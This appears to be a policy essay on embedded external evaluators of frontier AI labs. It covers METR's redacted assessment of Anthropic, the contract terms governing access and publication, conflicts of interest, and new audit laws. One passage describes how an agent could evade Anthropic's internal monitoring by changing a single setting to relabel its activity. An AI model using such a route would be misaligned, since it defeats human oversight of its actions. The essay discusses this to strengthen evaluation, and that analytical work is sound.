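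Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including how it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

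The roadmap argument is serious. If a change to training had made Anthropic's research much more efficient, describing it publicly would help competitors copy it. The argument is weaker for measurements of how far the models have improved, because competitors can't easily infer the method from a result. Some intermediate measurements may reveal both, and outsiders can't know how many of Anthropic's redactions covered such measurements.

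By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published one such measurement, the perplexity of the company's models, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes his view that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs the concern. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Perplexity covers only the first stage of training and is hard to compare between companies, so OpenAI's disclosure doesn't fill the gap that Anthropic left. It does suggest that a leading developer can publish some internal measurements of progress without finding the commercial cost prohibitive.

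Brinsa is less concerned about the speed-up than about how little of the evidence outsiders see, and how late they see it. He argues that if a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and he gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would let elected officials examine the full report without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, and McCandlish's two reasons do not obviously rule this out.

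Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so the company wasn't suppressing a finding, but the public never got an answer to a question METR had wanted to ask. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also disclosed that its willingness to criticise the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

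McCandlish said that the assessment was separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluator programme and had begun well before it. The two overlapped for about two weeks in October, when METR had people at Anthropic under both arrangements. The assessment is therefore evidence about what outsiders can learn from deep access, but we can't infer from its redactions how Anthropic will treat the embedded team's reports.

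### What METR learned and what the public learned

METR's team learned enough to change its mind about something important. It could compare benchmark scores with records of computing power, ask researchers why a number had moved, and notice when a new detail undermined an earlier explanation. But it relied almost entirely on Anthropic's data, had help from Anthropic's staff, and ran no tests of its own on Models 2, 3 and 4, which limits how much McCandlish's agreement adds.

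The public learned that a group of informed and initially sceptical people now think Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, in which the estimated speedup can easily shift between 1.1 and 2.9. But they can't see the evidence that led METR to settle near 2, so they can't offer the kind of criticism that Longino thought a community needs. Readers who trust METR have good reason to take a doubling seriously. Without that trust, they have only a fragile benchmark trend and the word of Anthropic, which was about to sell shares and whose investors might welcome news that it was speeding up.

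METR's criticism of the August risk report requires less trust. It concerns a difference between the public and private versions, both written by Anthropic, so anyone with access to both could check it in an afternoon. Anthropic told readers of the public version that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research, but told METR in the private version that it might have.

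## Who decides what embedded evaluators may see, conclude and publish?

In November 2026, METR published its estimate of the pace of Anthropic's research but left out most of its best evidence, because it had agreed in advance to let Anthropic redact anything non-public. Nobody broke a rule or misstated a fact. What the public can learn from an evaluator depends heavily on the terms the evaluator and developer agree on before the work starts. AI companies were negotiating such terms that autumn, after their chief executives had made large promises.

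On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace at which its models improve. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, according to Clubic. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to them, as Charnock and colleagues report, and that they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised outsiders employee-like access too, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", but the signatories did not agree on how the reviews should work.

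The promises were hard to turn into contracts. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, though by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell exactly what either company asked for. Some conflict was likely whatever the companies intended, because a detail about a model's training can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk.

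### What METR agreed with Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It gives six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, and encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

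Model architecture is among the few subjects that remain off limits to evaluators. According to Clubic, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can redact material in narrow, predefined categories. METR may dispute these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. In return, the six evaluators work under binding agreements and apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the evaluators' work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also keeps the evidence from the colleagues best able to notice a misreading.

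METR had made its own proposals the day before the announcement, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. METR later told Reuters that its report on Anthropic would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". Such openness lets readers know the limits of the evidence, though it doesn't oblige a company to reveal anything more.

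### Other evaluators have less freedom

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute in public. Anthropic starts newer partners on tighter terms while it checks that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work. This is a sensible reason to limit what they see but a weaker reason to control what they publish, since an evaluator who has seen little has few secrets to reveal.

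Anthropic told Reuters that in talks with evaluators it already knew, it had made clear that they would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved approval for new firms. SecureBio's position fits this account poorly. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, yet Anthropic put it in the lowest tier for SecureBio's review of the next one.

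Accenture, a consulting firm, has a different arrangement. Faculty, the AI business it bought in 2026, will attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic is paying for this first phase. When it announced the partnership in September, it said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and the details of Faculty's access were still unsettled.

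OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October, according to CNBC (2026), and promised details within weeks. Under the terms it had already said it favours, the company and its assessors would agree on scope and access before any testing. Assessors would control their findings and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. OpenAI would remove confidential information, and assessors could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

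An evaluator's freedom under these terms depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract, of a kind AI companies already use, that bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a contract defines everything non-public as confidential, the company can use its right to protect secrets to block publication of anything the public doesn't already know.

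### Choosing and paying the evaluator

A company can get a reassuring report from a competent, honest evaluator by choosing which one studies its model. Suppose that ten competent organisations could study the same borderline model, and that six would judge the risk acceptable while four would not. Choosing the evaluator by lot would give a 40% chance of a warning. If the company picks an organisation whose past reports it found sensible, the chance may be close to zero, and the report will still be the evaluator's honest opinion.

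METR's critics make a version of this complaint. Clubic reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, because METR came out of the AI safety movement and Anthropic has close ties to that movement. Any resulting bias could run in either direction. Evaluators who share Anthropic's view that advanced AI is dangerous may be quick to report danger, but if they also think careful companies should build it, they may be reluctant to conclude that Anthropic has been careless.

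The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, although choosing by lot would be difficult because so few organisations can do the work. Alternatively, the developer could choose one evaluator and let a public body choose another. Both would see the same material, so readers could compare their reports.

Accenture's case shows why an evaluator's other business with a developer matters, as well as who pays for the evaluation. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty's testers may never think about that business, but their managers still have to decide which findings deserve another month of work and how strongly to word a summary, knowing that a quarrel could lose another part of the firm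 a valuable client. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody with significant other business with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator. Accenture would seem to fail that condition even if someone else paid for the testing.

Anthropic defended paying Accenture directly on the grounds that the work was important and urgent, but said it would prefer pooled or government money in the long term. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became much more honest under a system that included a central pool of money, though the system also changed several other things.

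METR says its funding comes mainly from donations, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It is well funded for its size. CNBC puts its 2024 contributions at $13.6 million, and the commitments it received in six months of 2026 were about five times that. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, so readers at least know about ties such as its free use of the companies' models.

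### What the evaluator may look at

Suppose a developer asks an evaluator how well its monitoring software detects misconduct by agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. She plants 100 incidents and the software catches 95. Her report is accurate and reassuring. But if only 60% of the company's agent activity goes through Claude Code, the rest is unmonitored, and misconduct is equally common in both, the software catches only about 57% of all misconduct. The developer has biased the result through its choice of question, perhaps without knowing it.

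METR found a similar gap in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. The software covered only activity that Anthropic's systems had labelled as coming from Claude Code. Charnock and colleagues describe how an agent could escape monitoring entirely by changing a single setting to give its activity a different label. An evaluator who could test the monitor only on a prepared set of Claude Code transcripts could not have found this.

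Charnock's group therefore wants embedded evaluators to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and restrictions, and the alignment of the models. It also wants evaluators to have employee-like access and to get anything else they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Usually the burden is on the evaluator, who has to explain why she needs a document without knowing what it contains.

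Some refusals will still matter. For example, Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture could affect judgements about risk, because a model's design may influence how much reasoning it can do without writing it down. An evaluator could limit the damage by publishing the number and general subjects of the requests the company refused. Readers would then know roughly how much information she had been denied when she reached her conclusion.

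A developer can also bias an assessment by choosing when evaluators arrive. Staff can clear a backlog of unread alerts the week before, so that the evaluators' findings are accurate but unrepresentative. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as one option, but recommend continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. A permanent team can observe ordinary weeks and test again after the company says it has fixed a problem.

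In their November 2026 paper on verification bodies, Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the assessing, who pays and what the public sees. They worry that treating embedded work as the normal form of independent evaluation will narrow evaluation to questions that make sense inside a developer's office. For example, a model might draft emails for one customer and screen job applicants for another, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic can't see how an employer has set up the software or which applicants it rejects.

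This is a good argument against making embedded evaluation the only kind. It has less force against embedding evaluators to study what a company's own agents do on its own network, since no customer could observe that either. Kalkar's group wants every finding limited to the version, uses and conditions the evaluator examined, which would help with both problems. METR's summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5 follows this practice by covering whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly leaving out alignment, as Tom's Guide points out.

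### How much can six people examine?

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He preferred METR's arrangement to nothing, but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with an employee's volume of documents. He pointed out that large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He had seen small teams in security audits of large organisations find real faults in the areas they reached and leave the rest unexamined.

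An example supports him up to a point. Suppose a company has 100 internal systems, five of which have a serious flaw, and six people can properly examine 30 of them in a year. If they pick the systems at random, they have an 84% chance of finding at least one flaw, but on average they will find only 1.5 of the five. A small team can therefore be quite good at showing that a company has problems, but its work is a poor basis for saying that the company has none.

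Embedded evaluators could improve on a random choice of systems by starting with those that would do the most harm if they failed. If the company steered them towards systems in good order, the selection would be worse than random. In either case, readers need a list of what the evaluators did not examine.

More evaluators would help, but they are hard to find. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite all the money it has raised. Krell thinks the real test is whether Anthropic admits more people as its models become more capable.

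### Why the companies want limits

Some details of a company's safety work would help criminals. If METR had described how to avoid Anthropic's monitoring before the company fixed it, anyone controlling an agent on the network could have used the description. Other details, such as training methods and computing power, would help competitors. This information is valuable to companies that hope to sell shares at very high prices, and evaluators who learn it may later work with a rival.

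Evaluators can also lose information through carelessness or attack. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used them heavily. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. It regarded both as near-misses and increased its spending on security. A developer would be negligent to ignore these risks, but it can reduce them by having evaluators work on company hardware in its offices.

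Reuters reports that one precaution under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals. Applied to whole organisations, it would do a good deal of harm, because METR learned things from seeing four companies' systems in early 2026 that it couldn't have learned from one. Separate teams, like the one METR keeps at Anthropic, would let an organisation take the precaution and still study several companies, but teams of six at four companies would use up about half of METR's staff.

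Developers also worry that evaluators will uncover misconduct that leads to lawsuits or bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk partly through clear procedures for publication and for court orders that require an evaluator to disclose what she knows. Companies deserve less protection from bad publicity than they do for trade secrets, because evaluators are supposed to reveal when a company has misled the public, even if that embarrasses the company.

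### Supervision, and three dismissals at OpenAI

The companies have also discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams as they work. An observer could stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but could also affect what employees tell her. An engineer might privately tell an evaluator that his team has ignored a certain alert for months, but with a colleague in the room he may describe the official procedure accurately and leave out the ignored alert.

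A developer could protect its secrets without listening in on an evaluator's interviews. Its security staff could control what information leaves the company without telling the managers whose work is under review which logs the evaluator had opened or whom she had questioned. METR's proposal for private interviews would provide part of this confidentiality.

Supervision can also spoil a test. An evaluator who attacks a live monitoring system may set off alarms that waste people's time, so Charnock and colleagues mention that a developer could tag her activity and filter out the alerts. If the team that answers alerts can see the tag, she can still test the software, but she can't find out whether anyone would respond to a real incident. Only a few people outside that team should be able to tell that her activity is a test.

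Private interviews are of little use if employees are afraid to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", a spokesperson said. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed his account, according to CNBC, and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and working closely with safety organisations.

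Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and each account could be partly true. An employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. The company might then have a valid complaint about how the evaluator learned it, even though the public had a strong interest in knowing.

The effect on other staff is the same whichever account is true. If employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, the safe choice is to have none. An evaluator could then accurately report that nobody at the company raised serious concerns, even if some employees had them. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, and protection for those who follow it, would help more than general encouragement. The rule would have to be in place before staff speak to evaluators.

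### Redaction

A company's redactions can distort a report even if it never removes a finding for being unfavourable. Suppose an evaluator has five pieces of evidence that a model is improving quickly and five that it is improving slowly. The company removes only what would help a competitor. Methods that worked are worth copying and failed ones usually aren't, so the company removes four signs of fast progress and one sign of slow progress. Readers then see one sign of fast progress and four signs of slow progress.

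The evaluator can correct for missing evidence if she may still state her overall conclusion and say which way that evidence points. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrowly defined right of redaction, under which the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether the redactions matter to her conclusions. METR already makes such statements. With its report on four companies, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

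Such a statement is informative only to the extent that the evaluator is free to explain it. According to the German text on uncutnews.ch, some redactions in the November assessment were difficult even to describe without revealing what METR had to hide. If a detail is only temporarily dangerous to publish, as with a flaw that engineers can fix, the company could delay publication instead of deleting the detail. For information that stays sensitive, a second evaluator or a government body could read the full version and say publicly whether the cuts were justified.

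A developer's comments on drafts also need scrutiny. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. Feedback often corrects mistakes, but changes in emphasis affect what readers remember, and a redaction log wouldn't show that a warning had moved from the first page to the ninth. Publishing the first draft later, or at least a list of the requested changes, would let readers judge how the feedback affected the report.

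In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, gives a deeper reason to resist redactions. She argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements whose basis is hidden. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could verify. Investors can use an accountant's opinion without seeing every invoice because accountants share detailed rules for forming one. Evaluators of AI risk have no such rules, so their unexplained verdicts are much less useful.

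### Who can end the arrangement?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report may wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" An evaluator who takes no payment can still worry about losing access, as METR has acknowledged.

Developers' decisions about renewal could make the whole field more lenient even if no evaluator ever softened a report. In a hypothetical field of ten strict and ten lenient evaluators, the strict ones write a harsh report half the time, and the lenient ones a tenth of the time. Developers renew 95% of arrangements after a mild report and 70% after a harsh one. After eight quarterly reports, about two strict evaluators and five lenient ones remain, so the strict share of the field has fallen from half to less than a third.

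Fixed terms would slow this down if the company couldn't end them early because of a finding. An evaluator could also have the right to publish an explanation if a company ended the relationship. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter by evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A company that signed a contract with those protections would give up some of its power before it knew what the evaluators would find.

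### Where a warning goes

The Boeing representative who noticed the main causes of the 737 MAX crashes warned only people inside the company. An embedded evaluator who can publish is better off, but she may discover something urgent the day after a quarterly report, when the next is three months away.

Charnock and colleagues propose several steps for such cases. The developer would make a senior safety employee formally accountable for responding to findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would publish the recommendations it intends to adopt, along with a plan, and report regularly on its progress. As the practice matures, evaluators would also take grave concerns to a government body if everything else had failed.

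The senior employee is the weak point of this plan, because he may have approved the safeguard the evaluator is criticising. He could sincerely believe the problem is small and keep discussing it with her until the next report is due. To prevent this, any serious concern he hadn't resolved within, say, ten days would go to the board whether or not he agreed.

A report can also mislead by leaving out flaws that the company has already fixed. If evaluators find 30 flaws in a quarter and the company fixes 28 before publication, a report that describes only the remaining two will make the company look careful, even though its staff missed 30 flaws that six visiting evaluators could find. Listing the repaired flaws as well would show readers how many there had been and still give the company credit for fixing them quickly.

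### What the law requires

AI developers that have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues note, doesn't specify what that means in practice. A developer might consider a few days with the finished product appropriate when an evaluator wants a month with the company's internal systems.

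American states have taken different approaches. Kalkar and colleagues describe several laws and a bill in Congress concerning independent verification organisations, which are bodies that a government would license or approve to check AI systems:

| Measure | Does it make developers undergo a check? | Who selects or approves the checkers? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yes, the largest ones, every year from 2028 | The developer hires its auditor |
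| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | No | A state agency approves bodies that show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| Connecticut HB 5222, passed May 2026 | It creates a pilot programme | The state can select up to five bodies |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 | It would, every six months, for large developers | The Department of Commerce would license them |

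California also passed a companion law that requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, and Virginia has asked a commission to study whether verification organisations would be useful.

The Illinois audit is also narrow in scope. Auditors will check whether a developer complies with the relevant section of the law, whose requirements include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor could truthfully certify compliance even if she thought the plan was too weak to prevent a catastrophe. An embedded evaluator with METR's terms could say that the plan was too weak, but no law requires a developer to admit her.

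The federal bill would come closest to making checks compulsory and requiring outside approval of the people who do them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom and helped draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors that it supports the provision on verification organisations. A licence would keep out bodies that are plainly unqualified or dependent on a developer. But if the final law lets developers choose among licensed bodies, they could still pick the one they expect to be most lenient.
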